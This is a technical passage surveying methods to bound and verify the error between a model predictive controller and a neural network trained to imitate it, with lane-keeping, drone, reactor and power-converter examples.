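Not all discontinuous controllers are fragile, however. In a well-known example with two state variables, a command $u$ adds $u$ to the first and $u^3$ to the second. To bring both variables to zero, the controller must apply a negative $u$ when both are positive and a positive $u$ when both are negative. A continuous control law would have to pass through $u=0$ somewhere in between, and the system would stop there, so no continuous network can stabilise it.

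*Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC* (Allan and Rawlings, 2018) nevertheless proves that MPC with a three-step horizon tolerates small disturbances in this system. The optimal cost jumps along a curve in the state space, but after one move the state is in a region that the curve doesn't enter. The region approaches the curve only near the target, where the jump in cost also shrinks. So the original controller can be robust even though every continuous copy of it fails.

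### Unfinished solutions and soft limits

In practice, the recorded command is whatever the solver had found when it stopped. Allan and colleagues note that, for nonlinear problems, the solver is not guaranteed to find even a local optimum within one time step. They therefore analyse a controller that accepts any feasible plan at least as good as its warm start, and prove that it is robustly stable given a suitable terminal set and no hard limits on the state. But its command depends on the warm start as well as the state, so a car in the same state may receive two different commands, depending on how it got there. A network that receives only the state cannot match both commands, though neither is wrong.

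Even a solver that converges stops at some tolerance, and near an optimum a small relative error in cost can mean a much larger one in the command. In the toy problem, a command error of $e$ adds $2.5e^2$ to the cost as long as no limit is active. From an offset of 0.4 metres, the optimal cost is 0.256 and the best shift is 24 centimetres. A solver that stops within 0.0001 of the optimal cost, or 0.04 per cent, can still get the shift wrong by 6.3 millimetres, or 2.6 per cent. Solving the same state from several initial guesses gives an estimate of this uncertainty, and approximation errors smaller than the spread of the answers mean little.

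States without a usable answer have to be left out of the comparison, and there can be many of them. Alsmeier and colleagues started with a grid of 194,481 states for a simulated chemical reactor and kept the 60,626 (31 per cent) that were feasible and had a converged solution. The rest lack a reference command for different reasons, which would be useful to report separately. The controlled system should never reach a state from which no permitted plan exists, but it may reach one where the solver merely failed, and leaving that state out removes a difficult case from the test.

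Soft limits, such as those on the state in the MPC of Vu and colleagues, hide infeasible states because the optimiser can return a command even when no plan keeps the car within the limits. Allan and colleagues give a good reason for this design. A disturbance can push the system to a state from which it can no longer avoid an obstacle region. With hard limits, the solver would then return nothing, and a failsafe routine would have to take over. With soft limits and a large enough penalty, the optimal plan breaks a limit only when this is unavoidable. With a smaller penalty, it may break one just to reduce steering effort. In both cases, a policy that matches the optimiser perfectly also copies the violation. The solver returns the amount by which each plan exceeds its limits, so a check can record that amount and treat these states separately.

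### Inputs that only the optimiser receives

The MPC uses an initial guess and a warm start that the network doesn't receive. The network may also lack sensor or road data that the MPC has. If several situations give the network identical inputs, training on squared error makes it output the average of the MPC's commands in those situations, as it did at the obstacle. Its mean squared error can't be lower than the variance of those commands, and its worst-case error is at least half the largest difference between them.

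The network of Vu and colleagues, for example, received four curvature samples, while the MPC received ten. At 15 metres per second, with samples a tenth of a second apart, four samples cover six metres and ten cover fifteen. If the road bends after eight metres, the MPC may already be steering one degree left for a left-hand bend or one degree right for a right-hand one. The network's four samples are the same for both roads, so its best compromise is to steer straight, with an error of one degree on each.

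On the actual vehicle, the missing samples probably mattered little, because all ten cover only three centimetres of track, over which the curvature hardly changes. The missing rates of the lateral and heading errors probably mattered little too. The tyres barely slip at such a low speed, so the network could approximate both rates from the heading error, speed, curvature and previous steering angle, all of which it received. Most of its steering error therefore probably had other causes. On a faster car the tyres slip more, so these four values no longer determine the rates.

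One can test directly whether missing inputs explain the difference by training a second network of the same size on everything the optimiser receives. If its error is much smaller, the missing inputs explain most of the difference. One can also give the MPC only the four curvature samples, assume that the curvature stays constant after the last one, and compare the network with that controller instead.

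## How a bounded difference becomes a safety guarantee

The learned policy's command is the reference command plus an error, $\pi(x)=\kappa(x)+e(x)$. The car therefore moves exactly as it would if the reference controller were driving and a fault in the steering added $e(x)$ to every command. Engineers can design an MPC that tolerates such faults up to a stated size $\varepsilon$. If the approximation error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the safety guarantee of that design also holds for the learned policy. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, turned this argument into a complete design procedure and applied it to a simulated chemical reactor. Several later methods build on theirs.

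### How far a small error can push the car

Suppose a car is $x$ metres from the lane centre and each command shifts it sideways by $u$ metres. The reference removes a fraction $k$ of the offset at each step, and the copy adds an error $e$ of at most $\varepsilon$ metres:

$$x^+=x+u,\qquad u=-kx+e,\qquad |e|\le\varepsilon,\qquad 0<k\le 1 .$$

Here $x^+$ is the offset one step later. Substituting the command gives $x^+=(1-k)x+e$, so every old error shrinks by the factor $1-k$ while a new one arrives. After $n$ steps,

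$$|x_n|\le(1-k)^n|x_0|+\varepsilon\big[1+(1-k)+\dots+(1-k)^{n-1}\big].$$

The first term decays to zero, and the sum in brackets never exceeds $1/k$, so the eventual offset is at most $\varepsilon/k$. A constant error of size $\varepsilon$ pushes the car to this limit, so no smaller bound is possible.

Whether a given error size is safe depends on the reference controller and how much room the car has. With errors of up to 5 centimetres, a reference with $k=0.5$ keeps the eventual offset within 10 centimetres, but one with $k=0.1$ allows up to 50. If the car has 40 centimetres of room on each side, the copy of the stronger controller is safe, but the copy of the weaker one may leave the lane, even though both match their references equally well.

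The limit $\varepsilon/k$ describes the car's eventual distance from the centre, but a guarantee must also cover every step before that. If the car is within a distance $r$ of the centre, where $r$ is at least $\varepsilon/k$, then one step later it is within $(1-k)r+\varepsilon$, which is no more than $r$. The interval from $-r$ to $r$ is therefore an invariant set, meaning that a car that starts in it never leaves, so the error bound only has to hold inside the interval.

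### The same argument for a full model

A vehicle model has several state variables, limits on some of them, and a plan that extends over many steps. The argument still works, but it needs two constants. The Lipschitz constant $L_u$ limits how fast the model's next state changes with the command, and $L_x$ limits how fast it changes with the present state. Under the learned policy, the next state is

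$$f(x,\kappa(x)+e)=f(x,\kappa(x))+w,\qquad \lVert w\rVert\le L_u\varepsilon .$$

The error in the command is now expressed as a disturbance of the state, which is the form that most robust MPC designs are built to handle. As an example, *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (Lee, 2025) gives bicycle-model parameters for a simulated 1,150-kilogram car, with a time step of 0.01 seconds. With these values, a steering error of one degree during one step changes the lateral velocity by 2.4 centimetres per second and the yaw rate by one degree per second.

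Over a longer plan, the errors add up. Suppose the car follows the planned commands with an error of up to $\varepsilon$ in each. If the real state is a distance $d_n$ from the predicted one after $n$ steps, then $d_{n+1}\le L_xd_n+L_u\varepsilon$. Starting from $d_0=0$, the distance after $n$ steps is at most

$$r_n=L_u\varepsilon\,(1+L_x+\dots+L_x^{n-1})=\frac{L_x^n-1}{L_x-1}\,L_u\varepsilon ,$$

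where the last form requires $L_x\ne1$. In the lane example both constants are 1, so ten errors of 5 centimetres can add up to half a metre.

Alsmeier and colleagues use these radii for constraint tightening. The reference must keep its predicted state at least $r_n$ away from every limit at step $n$ and leave $\varepsilon$ of the command range unused. If the wheels can turn 28 degrees and the copy may err by up to 2, the reference plans with at most 26, so the copy never commands more than 28.

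The next step is to show that the tightened problem always has a solution. As in the proof without errors, the controller can reuse the remaining commands of its old plan. The car has arrived up to $L_u\varepsilon$ away from the predicted state, and $j$ steps later this error can grow to $L_x^jL_u\varepsilon$. But the old plan kept a distance of $r_{j+1}$ from the limits at that moment, while the new plan needs only $r_j$. The difference $r_{j+1}-r_j$ is $L_x^jL_u\varepsilon$, which is just enough to absorb the error.

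The end of the plan needs separate treatment, since the shifted plan may miss the terminal set by a little. Let the terminal set contain the states with $V_f(x)\le\alpha_f$. Alsmeier and colleagues surround it with a larger set, $V_f(x)\le\alpha$, from which one permitted command leads back into the terminal set. The shifted plan is certain to reach the larger set if

$$L_V\,L_x^{N-1}L_u\,\varepsilon\le\alpha-\alpha_f ,$$

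where $L_V$ is the Lipschitz constant of the terminal cost. The larger set must also respect the tightened limits. One extra command then completes the new plan, so the problem stays feasible.

Let $\mathcal X_N$ be the set of states in which the tightened problem has a solution. From any state in $\mathcal X_N$, the reference command plus any error up to $\varepsilon$ leads to another state in $\mathcal X_N$. By induction, if the car starts in $\mathcal X_N$ and the copy's error stays within $\varepsilon$ throughout the set, the car never leaves it. Every state in $\mathcal X_N$ satisfies the real limits, so the copy never breaks them. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) states this result as a short corollary for any MPC with the required robustness.

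This induction proves that the car stays within its limits, but not that it reaches the centre. In the scalar example, a persistent error can leave the car up to $\varepsilon/k$ from the centre. For linear models, Schwan and colleagues solve this by switching controllers. The network controls the system until the state enters a small invariant set around the target, where a proportional law takes over and removes the remaining error. They tested this on a power converter. A lane-keeping system could do the same with little extra computation, although its proportional law would also need protection against model errors.

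The engineer chooses $\varepsilon$ first, tightens the limits accordingly, and only then trains the network to copy the tightened controller. If the trained network's error exceeds $\varepsilon$, the engineer can't simply compare it with a larger $\varepsilon$, because changing $\varepsilon$ changes the limits and therefore the commands that the network should have copied.

### What the margin costs

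Alsmeier and colleagues show how expensive the tightening can become with a simulated drone that moves only up and down. Its altitude may lie between −20 and 40 metres and its vertical velocity may reach 25 metres per second in either direction. The command is a thrust of up to 30 newtons either way, and the design allows the network an error of 3 newtons. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, $L_x$ is 1.05 and $L_u$ is 0.05. Together with an allowance of 0.001 for other disturbances, each step contributes up to 0.151, so at step 29 the radius is

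$$r_{29}=\frac{1.05^{29}-1}{0.05}\times0.151\approx9.41 .$$

The tightening applies at both ends of each range, so protecting a plan that looks 1.5 seconds ahead removes 31 per cent of the altitude range and a little over 37 per cent of the velocity range. By step 46, or 2.3 seconds, none of the velocity range would remain, and no plan that long could satisfy the limits.

In 100 simulated flights, the network's thrust error never exceeded 1.35 newtons and no flight broke a limit. The margin was even larger for the simulated reactor, where the tightening given by the same formula removes about a quarter of each concentration range to cover an error 58 times as large as the largest one observed in closed loop.

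The drone flights are better evidence of safety than the theorem, because the published settings do not appear to satisfy the condition on the terminal set. Thrust changes the drone's velocity at once but its altitude only one step later. With the published terminal cost and $\alpha_f=100$, no thrust can therefore return some states with $V_f$ above about 116 to the terminal set in one step. If $\alpha$ is at most 116, the condition permits a thrust error of only about 0.4 newtons, even with the most favourable value of $L_V$. A smaller $\varepsilon$, a shorter horizon or a terminal set better suited to the drone would help.

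Much of the conservatism in the calculation comes from the unrealistic assumption that errors accumulate over the whole plan without correction. The actual controller measures the state and replans every 0.05 seconds. In the lane example, ten uncorrected errors of 5 centimetres add up to 50 centimetres, but with a correction of $k=0.5$ at each step, the total never exceeds 10 centimetres.

Hertneck and colleagues include such a correction in their proof. They assume that some feedback law exists that draws neighbouring trajectories together, so that a squared measure of their distance shrinks by a factor $\rho<1$ at every step. The law appears only in the analysis, and the MPC still applies the first command of its plan. At step $n$, the limits shrink by the fraction

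$$\bar\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,n}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ is proportional to the permitted command error. For their reactor, $\bar\varepsilon$ is 0.0022 and $\rho$ is 0.9913. The limits shrink by about 27 per cent at the end of a 180-step plan, and by no more than about half however long the plan is. The design permits an error of 0.0051 in a coolant flow that ranges from 0 to 2. An older robust MPC based on Lipschitz constants would have permitted at most $10^{-41}$ in the same problem, which no network could achieve.

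*Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) studies errors in the model rather than in a learned copy of the controller, but it also finds that stability counteracts the accumulation of errors. Its robustness bounds therefore hold for every horizon length.

Driving research often uses tube MPC to include the correction. The controller plans a trajectory $\bar x$ with commands $\bar u$ and applies $u=\bar u+K(x-\bar x)$, where the matrix $K$ steers the car back towards the plan. The real trajectory then stays within a tube of fixed width around the planned one, and the limits shrink by that width. Lee used tube MPC to keep a simulated car in its lane at 20 and 22.2 metres per second. The disturbance was road curvature, which the planning model left out, and there was no learned copy of the controller. The tube widens with speed and curvature, so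 the plan has least room in tight bends at high speed. An earlier version without a tube had occasionally left the lane in those conditions.

Lee's controller performed well in simulation, but its design does not guarantee lane keeping. It tightens the limits on lateral velocity and yaw rate, but not the two-metre limit on lateral offset. It also uses penalties instead of hard limits, so the optimiser can exceed the limits. A network trained to copy this kind of controller would need both the planned state $\bar x$ and the measured state as inputs, because the command depends on both.

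### A guarantee from the cost gap

Tightening the limits makes the reference more cautious in every state to tolerate errors that may be rare. A different argument uses the cost gap $\Delta(x)$ with an ordinary MPC, without tightened limits. The test is whether the reference's optimal cost still falls when the copy is driving.

Suppose that at least one permitted plan begins with the copy's command $\pi(x)$. The cheapest such plan costs $V_N(x)+\Delta(x)$, by the definition of the cost gap. The car applies the first command and arrives at $x^+$. As in the stability proof for the reference itself, shifting this plan by one step lowers its cost by at least the stage cost just incurred, $\ell(x,\pi(x))$. The best plan from $x^+$ can only be cheaper, so

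$$V_N(x^+)\le V_N(x)+\Delta(x)-\ell(x,\pi(x)).$$

If the cost gap is smaller than the current stage cost, the optimal cost falls, so it serves as a Lyapunov function even when the learned policy drives the car instead of the reference controller. Schwan and colleagues prove this for linear models, under the slightly stronger condition that the gap stays below the stage cost by a margin proportional to $\lVert x\rVert^2$.

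The toy problem shows how tolerant the condition is. Its terminal cost, $x^2$, is too low for the argument, but $1.618x^2$ works. With that cost, the reference removes 62 per cent of a moderate offset at each step, and an error $e$ produces a cost gap of $2.618e^2$. The gap is below the stage cost exactly when the copy's command leaves the car closer to the centre than before. At an offset of 40 centimetres, the reference shifts the car by 25 centimetres, but the condition accepts any shift towards the centre up to the limit of 30. An error bound of 5 centimetres would reject every shift below 20.

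The condition becomes strict close to the centre, because the stage cost approaches zero there. A copy with a constant error of 3 centimetres to the left fails the condition when the car is anywhere from 4.9 centimetres left of the centre to 2.2 centimetres right of it. Schwan and colleagues therefore require the copy to be continuous and to give exactly the right command at the target.

The state must also stay inside the region where the condition has been verified. A falling cost does not ensure this, because the state could leave the region while the cost is still falling, and the cost may rise again outside it. Schwan and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only starting states with $V_N(x)\le c$, where $c$ is small enough that all such states lie inside the verified region. The car cannot leave this set, because its cost would have to increase, which the condition rules out.

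Wang and colleagues extend the argument to nonlinear models and to copies that are slightly wrong at the target. With $x$ measured from the target, they require

$$\Delta(x)\le\eta\lVert x\rVert^2+\beta .$$

The constant $\beta$ is the part of the gap that may remain at the target. They also assume that the stage cost is at least $q\lVert x\rVert^2$, with $q$ greater than $\eta$, and that the optimal cost lies between $a\lVert x\rVert^2$ and $b\lVert x\rVert^2$. Inserting these bounds into the previous inequality gives

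$$V_N(x^+)\le\rho\,V_N(x)+\beta,\qquad \rho=1-\frac{q-\eta}{b}$$

(this $\rho$ is unrelated to the one used by Hertneck and colleagues). The inequality has the same form as the scalar lane example, with $\rho$ in place of $1-k$ and $\beta$ in place of $\varepsilon$. The optimal cost eventually falls to $\beta/(1-\rho)$ or less, and the distance from the target to at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{a(1-\rho)}} .$$

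For any $c$ of at least $\beta/(1-\rho)$, the set of states with $V_N(x)\le c$ is invariant if the assumptions hold throughout it. In the modified toy problem, a constant error of 3 centimetres gives a bound of 4.9 centimetres, which is exactly where the car settles. The bound will usually be looser in a more complicated problem.

The theorem requires a complete feasible plan from every state in the set, and networks do not reliably produce one. Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict all ten commands for a pair of simulated water tanks. The predicted plan satisfied every constraint in only 38.56 per cent of the 6,372 training states. Up to ten rounds of numerical correction raised this to 99.92 per cent, leaving about five states without a feasible plan. A learned policy that outputs only the first command avoids part of this difficulty because the checker can search for the rest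 of the plan offline, but a suitable continuation must still exist.

Vu and colleagues measured the cost gap of their steering networks but reported averages, which are not enough to apply this argument to their vehicle. The argument requires comparing the gap with the stage cost in each state. Even a falling cost would not by itself keep the car in the lane, because their limits on the state are soft.

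### What both arguments assume

The error bound, or the bound on the cost gap, has to hold throughout the invariant set, because the induction moves from one state to the next and a larger error at a single state can end it by pushing the car out of the set. Wang and colleagues report sampled bounds that hold, with 99 per cent confidence, for at least 95 per cent of the initial states in each part of the region, but they note that a bound with exceptions does not establish the closed-loop guarantee. One can compute the worst-case error exactly for linear models and sometimes bound it from solved examples for nonlinear models.

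The drive must also begin inside the set. With a tightened reference, this set is $\mathcal X_N$, the states in which the optimisation has a solution, so the car can check by running the solver once before it hands control to the network. For the cost argument, it would check in the same way that $V_N(x)$ is at most $c$. Tightening makes $\mathcal X_N$ smaller, so the system may not start if the driver switches on lane keeping while the car is already drifting towards the line.

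If the model's next state can also be wrong by $\varepsilon_\nu$, the reference must tolerate the copy's error and the model's error together, which means disturbances of size $L_u\varepsilon+\varepsilon_\nu$. With Lee's parameters and a car at 20 metres per second, one degree of steering error disturbs the state about as much as a bend of 160 metres' radius that the planning model ignores. A tube just wide enough for such bends could not also absorb a one-degree error from the network.

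The drone design reserves only 0.001 of its allowance of 0.151 per step for everything other than the network. A gust that pushes the one-kilogram drone with a force of more than 0.02 newtons exceeds this share, although the network usually leaves much of its own share unused. For cars, the necessary allowance is often a guess. *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving and Racing* (2022) uses tube MPC with a linearised vehicle model and assumes that the disturbance margin covers the linearisation error. If the real error is larger, perhaps because the tyres have started to slide, the proof no longer applies.

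The cost argument also needs an allowance for model error. Its inequality has no such term because it assumes that the car arrives exactly at $f(x,\pi(x))$. A disturbance can raise the optimal cost at the next state, so the decrease predicted by the model must be larger than this rise, at least outside some neighbourhood of the target. Where the optimal cost $V_N$ is discontinuous, a very small disturbance may raise it by a large amount, so the argument needs some continuity of $V_N$ when the model is imperfect.

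Finally, the tightening argument requires a reference MPC with a proven tolerance to disturbances. Driving well in tests doesn't establish that tolerance, and without it there is no bound to compare with the worst-case error $\gamma$. In that case, the engineer can redesign the reference with tightened limits and accept more cautious driving, or keep it and try to prove the cost condition.

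## Computing the largest difference for linear vehicle models

If the car's model and limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, one can compute the worst-case error $\gamma$ exactly, without sampling. The MPC law is then piecewise affine, meaning that the set of states divides into flat-sided pieces and the command within each piece is a constant plus a weighted sum of the state variables. A network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn an input $a$ into $\max(0,a)$, is also piecewise affine, and so is the difference between the two controllers. An affine function on a flat-sided piece is largest at a corner, so the largest difference occurs at one of a finite number of corners.

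### An example with three pieces

Suppose the state is a single number $x$ between −2 and 2. The reference command $\kappa(x)$ is $-x$, clipped to the range from −1 to 1, and the copy's command $\pi(x)$ is $-0.8x$. For $|x|\le1$ the commands differ by $0.2|x|$, which is at most 0.2. For $x>1$ the reference stays at −1 while the copy's command keeps decreasing, so the difference $\pi(x)-\kappa(x)$ is $1-0.8x$. It falls to zero at $x=1.25$ and to −0.6 at $x=2$. By symmetry, the worst-case error over the whole range is 0.6, at $x=\pm2$.

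Tests confined to $|x|\le1.5$, three quarters of the region, would never find an error above 0.2.

At $x=2$ the copy commands −1.6, which is outside the permitted range. Clipping its output to that range reduces the worst-case error to 0.2. Fabiani and Goulart (2021) point out in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* that clipping never increases the worst-case error, so it is worth adding before any comparison.

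In this example, we can check the corners at −2, −1, 1 and 2 individually. Larger problems have too many corners for this, but a mixed-integer linear program can find the one with the largest difference without listing them all. Such a program is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables, the switches, must be either 0 or 1.

### One switch for each neuron and each limit

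Suppose the input $a$ of a ReLU always lies between a negative number $\underline a$ and a positive number $\overline a$. With a switch $\beta$, four inequalities describe its output $z$ exactly:

$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z\le a-\underline a(1-\beta),\qquad z\le\overline a\,\beta .$$

If $\beta=1$, the second and third inequalities force $z=a$. If $\beta=0$, the first and last force $z=0$. Repeating these inequalities for every neuron describes the network exactly.

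For the MPC, one collects the planned commands in a vector $v$ and uses the linear model to eliminate the predicted states. The optimisation becomes

$$\min_v\ \tfrac12v^{\top}Hv+x^{\top}Cv\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad Gv\le h+Ex,$$

where the weights, the model and the limits determine the matrices and the vector $h$. A plan is optimal if and only if there are numbers $\lambda_i$ and $s_i$, one of each per limit, such that

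$$Hv+C^{\top}x+G^{\top}\lambda=0,\qquad s=h+Ex-Gv,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,\quad s_i\ge0,\quad\lambda_is_i=0 .$$

The slack $s_i$ is the room left before the plan reaches limit $i$, and the multiplier $\lambda_i$ measures how hard that limit pushes the plan away from where it would otherwise go. The last condition means that a limit pushes only when no room is left. Because it contains a product, Schwan and colleagues replace it with a switch:

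$$\lambda_i\le M\beta_i,\qquad s_i\le M(1-\beta_i),$$

where $M$ is a number larger than any multiplier or slack that can occur. If $\beta_i=1$ there is no room, and if $\beta_i=0$ there is no push.

The clipped law solves $\min_u\tfrac12(u+x)^2$ subject to $u\le1$ and $-u\le1$, so it has two switches, one for each limit. With both off, $u=-x$, which satisfies the limits only for $|x|\le1$. With only the first on, $u=1$ and $\lambda_1=-x-1$, which is non-negative only for $x\le-1$. By symmetry, with only the second on, $u=-1$ and $x\ge1$. The two switches cannot both be on. The three possible combinations give the three pieces of the law, where the largest errors are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, in that order.

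With both descriptions in place, one maximises the difference over the region:

$$\max\ \pm(u_\pi-u_\kappa)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\in\mathbb X,\ \text{the network's inequalities and the MPC's optimality conditions.}$$

Here $u_\pi$ is the network's command and $u_\kappa$ is the first command of the optimal plan. For steering alone there are two programs, one for each sign of the difference, and $\gamma$ is the larger result. The solver first allows the switches to take fractional values, which gives an upper bound on the error. It then fixes the switches one after another and discards any combination whose upper bound is below an error it has already found. If stopped early, it still provides a valid upper bound. The solution includes the state where the worst error occurs, and Fabiani and Goulart suggest adding that state to the training data before retraining.

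A lane-keeping problem with sixty inequalities and a network with three hidden layers of 45 ReLUs would need 195 switches. The road curvature ahead and the previous steering angle add ordinary variables but no switches. The region should also limit how quickly the curvature can change from one preview sample to the next. Otherwise the worst case could be an unrealistic road that bends alternately left and right every metre and a half.

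States without a feasible plan have no solution to the optimality conditions, so the maximisation omits them without warning. A large $M$ can also cause errors. If a solver accepts 0.00001 as zero and $M$ is a million, a multiplier can still reach 10 when its switch counts as off. Schwan and colleagues therefore compute tight values of $M$ by solving smaller problems beforehand.

### A proof for a power converter

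Schwan and colleagues studied a power converter whose state is a current and a voltage, and whose command is the duty cycle, a number between 0 and 1. They first compared a small learned policy with an ordinary MPC and found a worst-case error of 0.24, almost a quarter of the command range. It occurred at zero current and 6.79 volts, close to the corner of a region that ends at 7 volts. Because that MPC had no proven tolerance for errors, this figure alone could not establish stability. They instead established stability by verifying that the optimal cost falls in every state.

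They then designed a robust MPC that tolerates command errors of up to 0.1 and trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 of its solutions. The network's worst-case error was 0.073, which is below 0.1, so the network satisfies the constraints from every state in which the robust MPC has a feasible solution.

This is a complete proof for the linear model, but the network leaves only 0.027 of the margin that engineers normally use to cover the distortion that the converter's switching adds to the command. The hardware test used the first policy, not the robust one. That policy ran on an inexpensive microcontroller, took at most 27.5 microseconds per command and kept the voltage and current within their limits during start-up.

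### The size of the error and its slope

A bound on the error only shows that the system stays near its target, so Fabiani and Goulart also compute the error's Lipschitz constant. In the scalar lane example, the reference removes a fraction $k$ of the offset $x$ at each step. If the error $e(x)$ is zero at the target and has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $|e(x)|\le L|x|$, and the size of the next offset is at most $(1-k+L)|x|$. The offset therefore shrinks to zero when $L<k$.

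In the clipped example the error has a slope of 0.2 for $|x|<1$ and 0.8 beyond, so the constant depends on the region. Fabiani and Goulart need it only in a small neighbourhood of the target, because the bound on the error's size ensures that the system reaches that neighbourhood. To find the slope of the MPC law, they shift the state by one unit in each direction, keep the switches fixed and record how the command changes. A second mixed-integer program maximises the difference between this slope and the network's.

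Both computations were tested on systems of two to four masses connected to each other and to the walls by springs and dampers. Commands ranged from −1 to 1, the horizon was five steps, and the tests ran on a laptop. The neuron counts include the outputs.

| Case | Neurons | Time for explicit MPC (s) | Worst-case error (permitted) | Time (s) | Lipschitz constant of error (permitted) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
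| a | 41 | 122 | 0.002 (1.52) | 13 | 0.17 (0.19) | 8 |
| b | 42 | 810 | 0.007 (1.78) | 225 | 0.02 (0.21) | 0.8 |
| c | 73 | over 3,600 | 0.283 (1.00) | 1,179 | 1.49 (0.14) | 278 |
| d | 62 | over 3,600 | 0.009 (0.72) | 825 | 0.04 (0.12) | 43 |
| e | 62 | over 3,600 | 0.007 (0.71) | 1,083 | 0.001 (0.12) | 36 |
| f | 63 | over 3,600 | 0.031 (0.47) | 2,126 | 0.80 (0.10) | 1,371 |

All six networks passed the size test, and four also passed the slope test. The other two still controlled the masses almost as well as the MPC, with an average cost only about 0.001% higher over 1,000 starting states.

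Even a network that always output zero would pass the test of size in cases a and b, because its error would be at most 1, which is within the permitted error. This makes sense, since the springs and dampers would bring the masses to rest without any control. The permitted errors also depend on constants that Fabiani and Goulart estimated numerically, so the comparison is not fully rigorous, even though the error itself is exact.

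Schwan and colleagues compared the two methods on a system that behaves more like a car drifting sideways, which does not return to its lane by itself. The system has a position and a velocity, no damping, and a command between −1 and 1 that changes the velocity. Here the method of Fabiani and Goulart permits an error of only 0.167 for convergence to a neighbourhood of the target. Convergence to the target itself requires an error below 0.001 and a Lipschitz constant below 0.0436. The larger networks met the 0.167 limit, but none met the other two. The Lipschitz constant was generally orders of magnitude too large, because a network can follow the MPC's commands closely and still have small, steep ripples in its output.

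Schwan and colleagues could still prove that most of these networks, including very small ones, bring the system to its target. They did this by checking directly that the optimal cost falls at every step. For lane keeping, this suggests trying the cost condition before rejecting a network that fails the test of $\gamma$ or $L$.

### How the computation grows

Every neuron and every limit adds a switch, which doubles the number of combinations. The solver can discard most of them, but in tests on a workstation running 32 threads, Schwan and colleagues found that the solution time still grew exponentially with the number of layers and with the number of neurons per layer. It also rose as they lengthened the horizon from 5 to 20 steps, because each step adds limits. Computing the maximum error was faster than checking the cost condition for small networks but slower for larger ones.

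In the worst case, the comparison scales worse than explicit MPC, which has to handle the limits but not the neurons. But it was faster in both cases where Fabiani and Goulart could complete the explicit solution. All of this work is done before the car drives, so taking hours is acceptable. For comparison, Schwan and colleagues note that Hertneck and colleagues needed about 500 hours to validate their network statistically with 99 per cent confidence.

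The number of commands had a large effect on computing time. Cases a and b differ mainly in a second command, which increased the time from 13 to 225 seconds. The number of state variables mattered much less. Cases d and e have the same number of neurons and commands but different numbers of states, and they took 825 and 1,083 seconds. A controller that sets both steering and acceleration may therefore take much longer to check than one that only steers, while a few more inputs describing the road may add little time.

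Newer tools can handle the network part of the problem more efficiently. Verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN calculate bounds layer by layer and split a neuron into its two cases only where the bounds are too loose. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using this verifier for control problems, and *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) speeds up verification by using linear constraints to shrink the region being checked. However, these tools are built for networks, so comparing a network with an MPC also requires expressing the MPC in a form they can handle.

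*Mapping back and forth between model predictive control and neural networks* (Drummond, Baldivieso-Monasterios and Valmorbida, 2024) shows that an MPC with a linear model and quadratic cost is exactly a ReLU network with one unit per limit. If $y_i=\lambda_i-s_i$, then $\lambda_i=\max(0,y_i)$, because at most one of $\lambda_i$ and $s_i$ is positive. The network is implicit, meaning that each unit's input depends on the other units' outputs, so evaluating it requires solving an equation. An ordinary network that repeats the same layer can approximate it, and one with 1,000 layers reproduced the MPC's commands in an example with two state variables. *Firing Rate Neural Network Implementations of Model Predictive Control* (Gill and Li, 2026) also constructs networks from an MPC without training, for a simulated pendulum on a cart.

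A verifier could in principle compare the learned policy with such a network. But bounds usually loosen as they pass through more layers, so a network 1,000 layers deep may be a worse starting point than the optimality conditions. The exact comparisons above used small networks, with 100 hidden neurons for the converter and at most 72 for the masses.

### A bound without switches

Drummond, Duncan and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks*, avoid switches altogether and accept a looser answer. They describe both controllers by quadratic inequalities and combine these into a bound of the form

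$$|\pi(x)-\kappa(x)|^2\le\gamma_x\lVert x\rVert^2+\gamma_0 .$$

The clipped example shows the principle. Let $v=\kappa(x)$. The reference's command always lies between 0 and $-x$, so $v(v+x)\le0$. The squared error of the copy can be rearranged as

$$(v+0.8x)^2=0.64x^2+1.6\,v(v+x)-0.6v^2 .$$

The last two terms are never positive, so the error is at most $0.8|x|$. This argument relies on the weight 1.6. In larger problems, a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, finds the weights that give the smallest bound. Unlike the exact encoding, the method also covers smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. The exact encoding therefore can't handle the best network of Costa Vianna and colleagues, which uses sigmoid units.

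At $x=2$ this bound is 1.6, although the true error is 0.6, because the inequality also holds for $v=0$ and the bound has to cover a reference that does nothing. Similarly, all the inequalities for the MPC in the 2022 paper's general program hold for a plan of all zeros, so its bound on the error can never be smaller than the network's own command. Even a perfect copy that steers by five degrees would get a bound of at least five degrees in that state. Such a bound is far too loose for the safety arguments, which need errors much smaller than the commands.

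Drummond and colleagues tested the bound on a system with two state variables, using networks with 3 to 100 neurons in one hidden layer. The bound was fairly close to the largest sampled error for small networks and much looser for large ones. They attribute this to their description of the network, which gets rougher as the network grows. Part of the gap may also arise because larger networks fit the MPC better, which lowers the sampled error, while the bound cannot fall below the size of the command.

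### Fitting an MPC to a given network

The same paper also reverses the problem by using a semidefinite program to choose the objective and constraints of an MPC so as to minimise the bound on its difference from a given network. If this worked well, one could replace a network that is hard to interpret with an MPC whose objective and constraints are explicit, with a guaranteed bound on the error.

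As formulated, the program cannot achieve this. Its bound is again never smaller than the network's command, and an MPC that always commands zero can come arbitrarily close to the best achievable bound. Minimizing the bound therefore does not favor an MPC that resembles the network. The paper contains no example of a fitted MPC. Including the multipliers $\lambda$ would exclude the zero plan, but the conditions would then generally contain products of unknowns, making the problem nonconvex.

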